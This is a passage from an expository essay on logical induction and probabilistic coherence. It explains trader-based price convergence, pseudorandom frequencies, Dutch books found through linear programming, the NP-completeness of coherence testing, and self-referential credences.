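The amount the trader buys must vary continuously with the price. It buys a whole share at 25 cents or less, a fraction of a share between 25 and about 29 cents, and nothing above that.

The trader must also limit its possible losses, so it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. A trader that bought every day could have thousands of unsettled shares, and in some plausible world all of them would be worthless.

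Finally, the method must check whether a share is settled, which can take longer than its daily limit allows. On day n, it runs the check on each earlier list of theorems for only n steps, and treats the share as unsettled unless one of those runs has finished. This sometimes causes a longer wait than necessary, but the wait is always finite.

If the price were too high infinitely often, a similar trader would sell instead of buying. Neither trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price tends to 1/3.

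#### Random relative to the prices

The general result, Theorem 4.4.2 in *Logical Induction*, needs a definition of which sequences count as pseudorandom. A *weighting* gives each term i a weight w_i from 0 to 1, with an infinite total. It works like a selection rule that can pick a fraction of a term. Let t_i be 1 if A_i is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

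(w₁t₁ + … + w_n t_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n) → p

for every weighting that a polynomial-time program can write as a continuous function of the inductor's own prices up to that day. The theorem states that if A₁, A₂, … is quickly computable, every A_n is provable or disprovable, and the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, then

P_n(A_n) − p → 0.

The proof works only if the tests can use the prices. The trader above decides what to buy by looking at the price, so its purchases are a weighting that depends on the price, and the proof requires that a third of the shares it buys pay out. Suppose 1s had frequency 1/3 under every quick rule that ignored the prices, but only 1/5 on the days when the price was 25 cents. The trader would lose 5 cents a share on average, and the low price on those days would be justified.

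This could happen, because the program that sets the prices can run for far longer than any trader, so its prices may contain information that no trader could compute alone. "Pseudorandom" therefore means random relative to a particular inductor, and a sequence could be pseudorandom for one inductor but not another. Whether a pattern is irreducible depends only on quick rules that don't use anyone's credences as input. An irreducible pattern must also approach its frequency at a specified rate, which the definition of "pseudorandom" doesn't require.

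If every A_n is a theorem, every weighting gives a frequency of 1, so the price of A_n on day n tends to $1. In one of the paper's examples, a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof shows this for every input. The statements "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down, and a logical inductor learns to price the nth one near $1 by day n. It does so even if running the program on input n takes until day 2^n or much later.

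Evaluating the nth statement on the nth day is only a convention. The even-numbered and odd-numbered statements each form a quickly computable sequence too, so the inductor learns to assign correct probabilities to two new statements a day, or to n² statements by day n.

### Shared answers and changing probabilities

Theorem 4.4.2 doesn't apply when many statements share one answer, as in the coin example where each coin settles ten times as many questions as the one before. The fraction of true statements then swings back and forth forever, so the sequence has no limiting frequency. Theorem 4.4.5 handles this case by using fewer tests.

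The theorem considers only *patient* weightings. Let g(n) be a later day, such as the day when the answer to question n arrives. A weighting is patient for g if its total weight from day n to day g(n) never exceeds some constant. Suppose we replace the coins in the coin example with far digits of pi, which are either even or odd, and let g(n) = 10n. A rule that picks the first question about each digit is patient, because it gives a total weight of at most 2 to any stretch from day n to day 10n, but a rule that picks every question is not. Under patient rules about half the answers are "even", which is enough for the theorem to imply that the prices tend to 1/2. Restricting the weightings doesn't affect the trader in the proof, because it was already waiting for each answer before buying again.

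Theorem 4.4.5 also lets the probability change from term to term. It replaces the fixed p with a sequence p₁, p₂, …, which a quick program must be able to compute, with the help of the prices if necessary. The condition is that, under every patient weighting, the weighted average of p_i − t_i tends to 0. The conclusion is then

P_n(A_n) − p_n → 0.

This covers the easy-to-compute helper from an earlier section. Let p_n be 0.9 where the helper is 1 and 0.1 where it is 0. The prices approach these values as long as no patient test detects a further pattern.

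The theorem also has one-sided versions. If the long-run frequency is at least 0.3 under every patient test, the price can't stay below 0.3 by any fixed amount, and the same reasoning applies to an upper limit such as 0.7. So when a sequence supports only an interval of probabilities, the price lies within that interval in the limit, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

The theorem concerns only limits, so it doesn't distinguish between two sequences of probabilities whose difference shrinks to zero. Suppose repeated last digits of consecutive primes behave like coin flips whose probability rises slowly towards 1/4, as the conjecture in an earlier section suggests. An inductor that followed the conjectured formula and one that always assigned 1/4 would both satisfy the theorem.

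Some sequences are so irregular that they have no stable frequency even under patient tests. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker result for these sequences. Under any permitted weighting, the weighted average difference between price and truth repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0, though it may not stay there. If a quick program can determine whether each selected statement is true before the next one comes up, the average difference converges to 0.

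### How arbitrage produces coherence

Traders can also profit from logical relations between statements without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the ten prices for a far digit of pi add up to $1.05. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.05. When the digit is known, exactly one share pays out, so the trader pays $1 and keeps 5 cents. If the prices add up to 95 cents, the trader buys one share of each instead. Either way, it waits for the answer before trading again. A logical inductor therefore learns to make the ten prices for the nth digit in a sequence of such digits add up to about $1 by day n, even if the digit stays unknown for much longer.

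The same argument works for any linear relation that a fast program can generate, provided the sum of the coefficients stays bounded. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches $3, even if no one can tell which three are true.

These relations also correct the mistake about two hard sequences X and Y that are always equal. Suppose each has frequency 1/3 and is pseudorandom relative to the inductor. The frequency theorem then implies that the prices of X_n and Y_n approach 1/3. A reasoner that assumed independence would price "both are true" at 1/9. A trader could buy that share for 11 cents, sell a share of X_n for 33 cents, and keep the 22-cent difference, because the two shares always end up with the same value. The price of "both are true" must therefore approach 1/3, and the price of "exactly one is true" must approach 0. The argument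 needs only a proof of each separate equality, not a general proof that X and Y are equal, and each equality has a proof because every term of either sequence is provable or disprovable.

Here the frequency theorem gives the 1/3, and arbitrage extends it to the combination. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is also inductively coherent, so one condition on prices gives both the learned frequencies and the coherence that earlier methods achieved separately.

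#### The limiting prices

Similar trades show that the price of each single statement converges and that the limits are coherent.

*The price converges.* If the price of A kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share after each fall and sell it after each rise. The trader would gain at least 20 cents per cycle and never hold more than one share.

*The prices of provable statements approach 1.* Suppose A is provable but its price settles at 95 cents. Once the proof is on the list, a trader buys a share every day and gains about 5 cents each time. If a statement is disprovable, the trader sells shares instead.

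*Prices of mutually exclusive statements add up.* Suppose A and B can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "A or B" settles at 75. Each day, a trader sells one share of "A or B" for 75 cents and buys one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents. Once the list contains a proof that A and B exclude each other, the payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader gains 5 cents a day.

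The limiting prices are therefore coherent, even for undecidable statements. This settles the open questions from the 2015 paper on the Benford test, though the result on frequencies uses the new definition of pseudorandom.

The limiting price of an undecidable statement also stays strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a statement sank to 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total and end up with an unlimited number of shares. Since no disproof ever appears, there is always a plausible world where every share is worth $1, so its plausible net worth would grow without limit. (It would never actually collect anything, which shows how much the definition of exploitation depends on plausible worlds.)

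### Why nobody can compute the limits

As the first section mentioned, Mercier and colleagues proved that no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic. Their argument starts by supposing that a program could calculate such probabilities to any desired accuracy. Then another program could do the following:

1. Take the first statement of arithmetic. Calculate the probabilities of the statement and its negation more and more accurately until one of them is clearly above 0, and keep that one.
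2. Take the next statement, and do the same for its combination with everything kept so far.
3. Continue through all the statements.

The kept statements would form a complete and consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and that a program can compute. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory.

The best possible result is a probability that is computable *in the limit*, meaning that a program can output guesses that converge to it. Mercier and colleagues build an example by going through the statements in order and adding each one unless its negation already follows from those added before it. Statements in the resulting theory get probability 1 and all others get 0. Mixing several such theories gives probabilities in between.

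A program can compute a logical inductor's prices for each day. These prices aren't fully coherent on any particular day, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them. They are still computable in the limit, because the daily prices converge to them, and this is the most that the theorem allows.

Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that are computable only in the limit. A program can't tell how close its current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low, and for finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." This objection is strong for undecidable statements, where the limit is the only target, but weaker for hard-to-compute sequences. In the limit, the probability of "the nth far digit of pi is a 7" is 0 or 1, but a bounded reasoner wants the earlier estimate of 10%.

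"Logical Induction" also explains why a logical inductor can't generalise in one way many people would like. Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "every number has property F" to be the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it. The paper proves that for statements of pure arithmetic, this condition together with the basic laws forces every truth to have probability 1 and every falsehood 0, so no arithmetical formula can define the probabilities. A logical inductor must therefore violate the condition. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic. The price of the nth case tends to $1, but the price of the whole conjecture always stays at least some fixed amount below $1.

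The paper ends with the open problem of how to define a computable probability function that learns logical facts. One suggestion is to require only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. Logical induction replaces the goal of finding one good probability function with that of finding a good sequence of them.

### What the method costs

The first drawback is running time. The search for prices goes through lists of fractions one by one, and for each list it checks the day's order in every combination of truth values. With only 100 statements, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations and about 10^200 ways to price the statements in whole cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the total running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions. They say their algorithm is not meant for practical use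 and compare it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which nobody can run either. A stricter limit on the traders than "polynomial", such as n² steps, would produce an inductor that needs less computation but recognises fewer patterns.

If finding a day's prices takes more than 2^n steps, the program could have used that time to compute f(n) and give it a credence of 0 or 1. A price of 1/3 is sensible for a reasoner with a trader's time limit, but this method of finding it takes far more time than a trader has. The 2015 algorithm had a milder form of the same problem. A sequence is hard for the inductor itself only if computing its terms takes longer than the inductor's running time, and the paper's example uses digits of pi whose positions grow far faster than 2^n.

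There is also no useful limit on how long the prices take to become good. For provable statements, no program can even calculate a day after which the price is sure to stay above, say, 99 cents. If a program could do this for every statement and every such threshold, it could also decide whether any given statement A is provable:

- Search for a proof of A.
- At the same time, look for a day after one of the deadlines on which the price of A is still at or below the corresponding threshold.

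If A is provable, the first search succeeds. If A isn't provable, its price settles at a value below $1, so the price eventually misses a deadline and the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in this way.

The trader that gains a twelfth of a dollar per share must wait as long between purchases as EvOp did between counted questions in the previous section. If the list of theorems settles f(n) on day 2^n, the trader's first five shares bring an expected gain of about 42 cents, and it doesn't buy the sixth until day 2^65,536. Other traders can buy more often by holding many unsettled shares at once, but they need larger budgets, and the construction gives those budgets smaller weights.

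The criterion also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. They give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. Such a change alters each trader's total by only a finite amount, so it can't turn limited gains into unlimited ones. A reasoner who has to bet tomorrow on the 10^100th digit of pi can't tell from the criterion alone whether the inductor's price is good.

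### Judging an agent by its bets

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement, whether or not anything depends on it, and has no way to choose which statements should get more computation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, starts instead with an agent that faces a series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives the actual reward.

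The theory uses hypotheses in place of traders. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, and it must keep testing hypotheses that promise more than its own estimate. It may reject such a hypothesis only if the rewards fall short of the promises in those tests.

Suppose an agent chooses each round between a sure 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a new far digit of pi is a 7. One hypothesis is that buying the ticket earns at least 9 cents on average. If the agent keeps estimating that it will earn less than 9 cents, it has to keep testing this hypothesis by buying tickets. The tickets pay 10 cents on average, so the agent never finds grounds to reject the hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that buying the ticket earns at least 20 cents on average. If that were true, 1,000 tickets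 would pay about $200 or more, but they pay about $100, so the agent can reject it. The agent ends up buying tickets and valuing them at about 10 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for random and pseudorandom lotteries.

The agent arrives at 1/10 without stating a credence in anything, so the theory more directly answers Savage, who wanted to know how to bet on a remote digit. But the agent estimates only the value of the option it picks, so the theory requires much less coherence than logical induction does. An agent that buys tickets on "7" need not have any view about "not 7" until someone offers it that bet. The agent also learns from rewards it has already received. If nobody ever computes the digits, the tickets never pay out, and the agent can't run the tests it needs to learn their value. A logical inductor has the same trouble learning frequencies,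 since its traders also wait for answers, but it can still learn from arbitrage between statements that nobody ever settles.

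## How can a reasoner check that its beliefs remain coherent?

A logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit, but the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that they are coherent on any particular day. A reasoner with a finite list of credences can check today whether they are coherent, without knowing which of the statements are true.

### The full test

Let X and Y be statements about one term from each of two hard sequences, and let Z be the statement that X and Y have different truth values. Suppose the reasoner gives X and Y a credence of 1/3 each. To find the coherent credences for Z, list every combination of truth values that logic allows. X and Y determine Z, so there are only four:

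| Row | X | Y | Z | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | true | true | false | a |
| Only X true | true | false | true | b |
| Only Y true | false | true | true | c |
| Neither true | false | false | false | d |

The credences are coherent if the rows can be given nonnegative weights that add up to 1, with the credence in each statement equal to the total weight of the rows where it is true. For X this means a + b = 1/3, and for Y it means a + c = 1/3, so b and c both equal 1/3 − a. The credence in Z must then be b + c = 2/3 − 2a. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1/3, the credence in Z can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so a credence of 0.8 would be incoherent.

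Looking for weights that satisfy equations like these is a problem in linear programming, a standard branch of applied mathematics with good software. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) traces the underlying question to George Boole, who asked in 1854 how to find the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) begins with an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson in which A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.3, and "if A then B" has probability 0.6. These probabilities are incoherent. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which has probability at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. So "if A then B" can have probability at most 0.5.

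#### The Dutch book that comes with a failure

Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual. Here the dual's unknowns are stakes on the statements instead of weights on the rows. By a theorem about linear inequalities, exactly one of the two problems has a solution. So if the test fails because no weights produce the credences, there is always a Dutch book, which is a set of stakes that wins money in every row.

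If the reasoner has a credence of 0.8 in Z, the bettor sells the reasoner a $1 bet on Z for 80 cents and buys $1 bets on X and Y from it for 33.3 cents each. That leaves the bettor with 13.3 cents before any bet pays out.

| Row | Bettor receives on X and Y | Bettor pays on Z | Bettor's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $2 | $0 | $2.133 |
| Only X true | $1 | $1 | $0.133 |
| Only Y true | $1 | $1 | $0.133 |
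| Neither true | $0 | $0 | $0.133 |

These stakes work because Z ≤ X + Y in every row, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Any weighted average of the rows also satisfies this inequality, but the credence in Z is 0.8, while the credences in X and Y add up to only 2/3. Credences in X, Y and Z are coherent exactly when they satisfy this inequality and three others: X ≤ Y + Z, Y ≤ X + Z and X + Y + Z ≤ 2.

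#### Which rows to include

If the reasoner used every truth of arithmetic to rule out rows, only the actual row would be left, and any credence other than 0 or 1 would fail the test. The test is useful for hard sequences only if the reasoner crosses out just the rows it has shown to be impossible, in line with Hacking's relaxed standard of coherence.

The list of rows therefore gets shorter as the reasoner proves more. Suppose it gives Z a credence of 4/9, which passes the coherence check, and then proves that X and Y have the same truth value. The rows "only X true" and "only Y true" disappear, so the credence in Z must now be 0.

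Crossing out rows never makes new weightings possible, so credences that fail the test will keep failing until the reasoner changes them. Credences that pass need to be tested again after each new proof. The reasoner must recheck more than the statements in the new theorem. For example, if it proves that X and Y are equivalent and already knew that Y is equivalent to W, then X and W must also have equal credences.

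### What the full test costs

With n basic statements there can be up to 2^n rows, which is 8 for three statements and about 10^30 for a hundred. Showing that the credences are coherent doesn't require all of them. Georgakopoulos and colleagues point out that if any weighting produces a list of m credences, some weighting with at most m + 1 nonzero weights does too. Someone who already had the right 101 rows could quickly convince a reasoner that its 100 credences are coherent, but finding those rows is difficult.

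Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. The problem remains NP-complete even if each statement has the form "P or Q", where P and Q are basic statements or their negations. Fast methods exist for deciding whether such statements can all be true together, so the probabilities make the problem hard.

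The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a list of credences. The puzzle gives some points, with lines joining some of them, and asks for a way to colour every point red, green or blue so that joined points have different colours. The credences are as follows:

1. For each point, give a credence of 1/3 to each of "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue".
2. For each point and each pair of colours, give a credence of 1 to the statement that the point does not have both.
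3. For each line and each colour, give a credence of 1 to the statement that the two ends do not both have it.

Suppose these credences are coherent, and take any row with a positive weight. The second group of credences ensures that each point has at most one colour in that row. The first group ensures that each point has one colour on average, so it must have exactly one in every row with a positive weight. The third group ensures that joined points have different colours, so the row is a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, any solution gives two more when its colours are cycled once or twice from red to green, green to blue and blue to red. If each of the three solutions has a weight of 1/3, every point is red, green and blue a third of the time each, so the credences are coherent.

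A fast test for coherence would therefore also be a fast test for whether a colouring exists, and no known colouring test is fast on every puzzle. A puzzle with 50 points and 120 lines translates into 660 credences and a truth table with about 10^45 rows.

Practical methods avoid writing out all the rows. In the method Finger describes, a program starts with a few rows and solves the problem for those rows. If no weights work, the dual solution gives stakes that win in all the rows listed so far, and the program searches for a consistent row where these stakes don't win. If it finds one, it adds the row and tries again. If there is none, the stakes win in every consistent row, so they are a Dutch book.

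Suppose the program tests a credence of 4/9 in Z and starts with only the rows "both true" and "neither true". Z is false in both, so selling the reasoner a bet on Z looks like a sure win. The search then finds "only X true", where the bet pays out. Another round adds "only Y true", and the weights exist with all four rows.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that a related method needs only a polynomial number of rounds, so all the difficulty is in the search for rows. They also show that the whole test takes polynomial time when each statement involves at most two basic statements and the connections between the basic statements never form a circle.

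### Cheaper checks and what they miss

A simple partial check is to write each relation the reasoner has proved as an inequality, then add up the credences to see whether they satisfy it. Finger gives an example in which incoherent credences pass this check. A doctor's hypothesis is that a disease requires at least two of three genes, and each gene turns up in 60% of patients. The hypothesis can be written as three relations, one for each pair of genes, in which the patient has at least one gene of the pair. Each relation requires two credences to total at least 1, and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so all three checks pass.

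But every patient must have at least two of the genes, so the three credences should total at least 2, but they total only 1.8. If the hypothesis is true, a bettor who buys all three bets for $1.80 gets back at least $2. (Finger's Dutch book also includes bets on the hypothesis, so it wins 20 cents even if the hypothesis is false.) Adding the three inequalities shows only that the total must be at least 1.5. The limit of 2 holds because a patient has a whole number of these genes, which no combination of the separate checks takes into account.

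A longer list of inequalities would catch this case. But *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no polynomial-size set of linear constraints can guarantee that credences in compound statements fit a probability function.

#### Small groups

A reasoner can also run the full test on every small group of statements, in the spirit of Gaifman's proposal that credences need to cohere only within a set the reasoner can survey. Testing every group of three catches the doctor's mistake. A list of 1,000 statements has about 166 million such groups, each with at most eight rows, so a computer can test them all.

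Checking only small groups of statements misses inconsistencies that appear in larger groups. Take 100 terms of a hard sequence, and consider the statements "the 1st and 2nd terms are equal", "the 2nd and 3rd terms are equal" and so on up to the 99th and 100th, together with "the 100th and 1st terms differ". At least one of these 100 statements must be false, so coherent credences in them add up to at most 99. If a reasoner gives each statement a credence of 0.995, the total is 99.5, and a bettor who sells it a $1 bet on each one at that price makes at least 50 cents. Yet any 99 of the statements can have any combination of truth values, so every smaller group passes the check. The connections between the terms form a circle, which the easy case of Georgakopoulos and colleagues rules out.

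#### Random spot checks

A reasoner with too many groups to test can check some at random. If 1% of the groups are incoherent, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. If only one group in 166 million is incoherent, the same checks have about a 1 in 550,000 chance. Random checks can therefore give good evidence that incoherent groups are rare. But a bettor looking for an incoherent group doesn't choose at random, and needs only one to make a Dutch book.

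#### Measuring the damage

When a check fails, the reasoner can measure how incoherent its credences are by their distance from the nearest coherent ones, or by the amount a bettor can be sure of winning by betting against it. According to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a paper about language models, De Bona and Finger showed in 2015 that these two kinds of measure coincide and that linear programming can compute them.

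In the example with Z, a bettor who can stake at most $1 on each statement can guarantee a win of at most 13.3 cents. The smallest total change that makes the credences coherent is also 0.133, since the reasoner can lower Z from 0.8 to 0.667 and leave the others alone. If the bettor can stake only $1 in total across the three statements, the guaranteed win drops to 4.4 cents. This matches a distance that counts only the largest change, because the reasoner can restore coherence by raising X and Y by 0.044 each and lowering Z by 0.044. A degree of incoherence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limit on the stakes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) lists measures with both kinds of limit.

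A reasoner that measures this distance can also repair its credences by moving to the nearest coherent ones. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which exactly one coherent set is nearest, for a whole family of distances. With the squared distance, the nearest coherent credences to 1/3, 1/3 and 0.8 are about 0.378, 0.378 and 0.756. Moving to them lowers the reasoner's total squared penalty whatever the answers turn out to be, by about 0.18 if X and Y are both true and by about 0.006 otherwise.

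The repair doesn't show which credence was wrong, though. If the reasoner got 1/3 for X and Y by counting many earlier terms and only guessed at Z, the repair makes two good credences slightly worse to improve a bad one. The reasoner would do better to keep 1/3 for X and Y and lower its credence in Z.

### What a reasoner can learn about its own credences

A reasoner needs to know its credences to run any of these checks. This is not trivial for a logical inductor, because it must assign credences to statements about its own credences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to do this correctly. Let A_n be the statement that the nth in a series of far digits of pi is a 7, and suppose the inductor's credence in A_n on day n settles near 10% as n grows. Then its credence on day n that "on day n, the credence in A_n is between 9% and 11%" approaches 1, and its credence on day n that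 "on day n, the credence in A_n is between 20% and 30%" approaches 0.

The guarantee applies only when the price is inside or outside the stated range by more than a small margin of error, which can shrink towards zero as n grows. The ends of the range may depend on the inductor's prices, so the inductor can learn whether its price for Z_n is below the sum of its prices for X_n and Y_n, one of the four inequalities from the full test. Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one holds along a sequence of statements and only in the limit.

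#### A sentence about its own price

Gödel's methods can be used to write a statement L_n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. At 40 cents, L_n is true and each share is worth $1, so traders gain by buying. At 60 cents, L_n is false and each share is worthless, so they gain by selling. No price can be right in the ordinary sense, because any price below 50 cents makes a share worth $1 and any other price makes it worthless.

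Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for L_n on day n approaches 50 cents. Because traders' orders must change gradually with the price, the inductor can set the price so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. After day n, anyone who can compute the price precisely enough knows whether L_n was true.

A reasoner that wanted to minimise its squared penalty would also choose 1/2. If it states a credence q below 1/2, L_n is true and the penalty is (1 − q)², which is more than 0.25. If it states 1/2 or more, L_n is false and the penalty is q², which is smallest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.25.

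This doesn't contradict the result about the inductor knowing its own prices. "The price of L_n is below 50 cents" is equivalent to L_n, so it also has a price of about 50 cents, as if the inductor didn't know whether the price of L_n was below 50 cents. But that result has a margin of error, so its guarantee doesn't apply when the price is this close to the threshold. Other thresholds work the same way. If a statement says that its own price will be below 80 cents, its price approaches 80 cents, and to an efficient trader the statement looks about 80% likely to be true.

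#### Trusting later credences

A reasoner can also compare its credences with those it expects to have later. Suppose its credence in "the far digit is even" is 0.5 today, and it knows that it will have computed the digit by next month. It should expect its credence to be near 0 or 1 by then, but the average of those possible credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, should still be 0.5. If the reasoner were sure that its credence would be 0.6 next week, a bettor could buy a bet from it today for 50 cents that pays $1 if the digit is even, then sell the bet back next week for 60 cents.

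*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a bettor can gain from such a mismatch. If D is the gap between the reasoner's current credence in a yes-or-no statement and the average credence it expects to have later, the largest guaranteed loss is D/(1 + D) of the reasoner's starting wealth, under betting rules that limit what it can owe. A gap of 0.1 can therefore cost it up to about 9%. According to the paper, the mismatch doesn't imply that either prediction is inaccurate.

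A logical inductor learns to avoid this mismatch. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any quickly computable sequence of statements, the difference between its price for the nth statement on day n and the price it then expects to set on a chosen later day shrinks to zero as n grows. It also learns to trust its later prices, so the probability it gives a statement, conditional on the later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95%, even if today's price is low.

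The exact version of this theorem needs an exception for statements like L_n. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price on some later day is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, the statement is false, so today's credence conditional on such a price should be near 0 rather than 1/2 or more. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "above 50 cents" with one that takes effect gradually around the threshold. Conditional only on the later price being extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor's credence in the statement is about 1/2.

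### Are the axioms themselves consistent?

The reasoner uses its axioms to cross out rows. If the axioms were inconsistent, every statement and its negation would have a proof, so no row would survive and every set of credences would fail. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits the reasoner's ability to rule this out. A theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but then the same question arises about set theory.

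A logical inductor that reasons from Peano arithmetic can become confident that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic, which is a weaker claim than full consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, such as f(n) = 10^(10^n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" approaches 1 as n grows. Each of these statements has a proof, because a program could check every possible proof up to that length, although the check would take far too long to run when f grows this fast.

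A reasoner that simply assumed consistency until it found a contradiction could match this, but it would go on trusting an inconsistent theory for a long time if the theory's shortest contradiction were very long. A logical inductor does better. If a quick program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

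The statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is different because it sets no limit on the length of proofs. If the axioms prove only truths, they prove neither this statement nor its negation, so its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. The inductor can be almost certain that no contradiction will turn up within any given computable limit, but it never becomes certain that there is none.

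### Coherent and wrong

A reasoner that mistakes two equal hard sequences for independent ones gives Z a credence of 4/9 for every pair of terms. Its credences pass the full test, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9 on the four rows. They also pass every partial check and the comparison with later credences, since the reasoner expects to give Z the same credence tomorrow. But Z is false for every pair, so the reasoner's squared penalty on Z is about 0.198 each time, while a credence of 0 would have no penalty.

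A failed check, by contrast, can reveal an error before any answers are known. Suppose a reasoner gives credences of 1/3, 1/3 and 0.8 to X, Y and Z for each of 900 pairs of terms. The true values for each pair match one of the four rows, so the frequencies over all 900 pairs are a weighted average of the rows and are therefore coherent. The reasoner's credences are not coherent, so the differences between the three credences and the corresponding frequencies must total at least 0.133. This argument requires the reasoner to use the same credences for every pair. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* reports that none of the earlier work on measuring incoherence gives a general bound on calibration error.

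Even where incoherence implies an error, the error may be tiny. A reasoner that gives 0.101 to each of the ten possible values of a far digit of pi is incoherent, because its credences add up to 1.01. If each value turns up a tenth of the time, its total squared penalty averages 0.90001 per digit, compared with a best possible average of 0.9. A reasoner that gives 0.91 to "7" and 0.01 to each other value is coherent, but its penalty averages about 1.63.

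To find the mistake about Z, the reasoner has to compare its credences with the settled answers for terms where it knows both X and Y. It therefore needs to store each answer in order, not just running totals. If it remembers only that X and Y were each true for 300 of 900 terms, Z could have been true anywhere from 0 to 600 times.
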